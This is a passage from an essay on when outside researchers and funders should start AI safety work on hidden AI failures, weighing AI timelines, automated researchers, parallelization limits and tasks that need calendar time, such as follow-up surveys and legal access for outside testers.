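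Starting early can now mean starting before companies have a strong commercial reason to act. For hidden failures, that means before customers rely on AI for important work they can't check, and before an incident makes the problem obvious. This may leave a few years to do the research, or less for some uses. A theory that takes 25 years would be ready in 2051, so it would help only if AI develops slowly or governments slow it down. A five-year project is a more reasonable bet, especially if parts of it are useful sooner.

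Different outsiders can prepare for different timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work to account for this uncertainty. A foundation might pay for experiments on current models in case there is little time, and for doctoral students in case there is more. A student who starts in 2026 may not finish until 2031, so funding doctoral students is a poor response to a danger that arrives in 2028.

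Automated researchers could make waiting more attractive, because a project that takes a person a year might later take an AI system a day. But under the square-root rule, a hundred times as many researchers achieve only ten times as much, whether they are people or machines. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes cases in which such limits slow an explosion in technology and others in which they prevent it. It also notes that AI systems could get better at choosing what to study much faster than people do. If so, late work could be far more than 3.2 times as productive, and outsiders should avoid spending years on tasks that agents will soon do easily.

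Some useful work takes time however many researchers there are, such as asking users months later how a chatbot's advice turned out, or applying the same checks to several generations of models. Outside testers may also need years to negotiate legal access to developers' systems. If nobody records how customers react to the faults in this year's models, researchers in 2030 won't be able to collect those reactions, even with many AI assistants.
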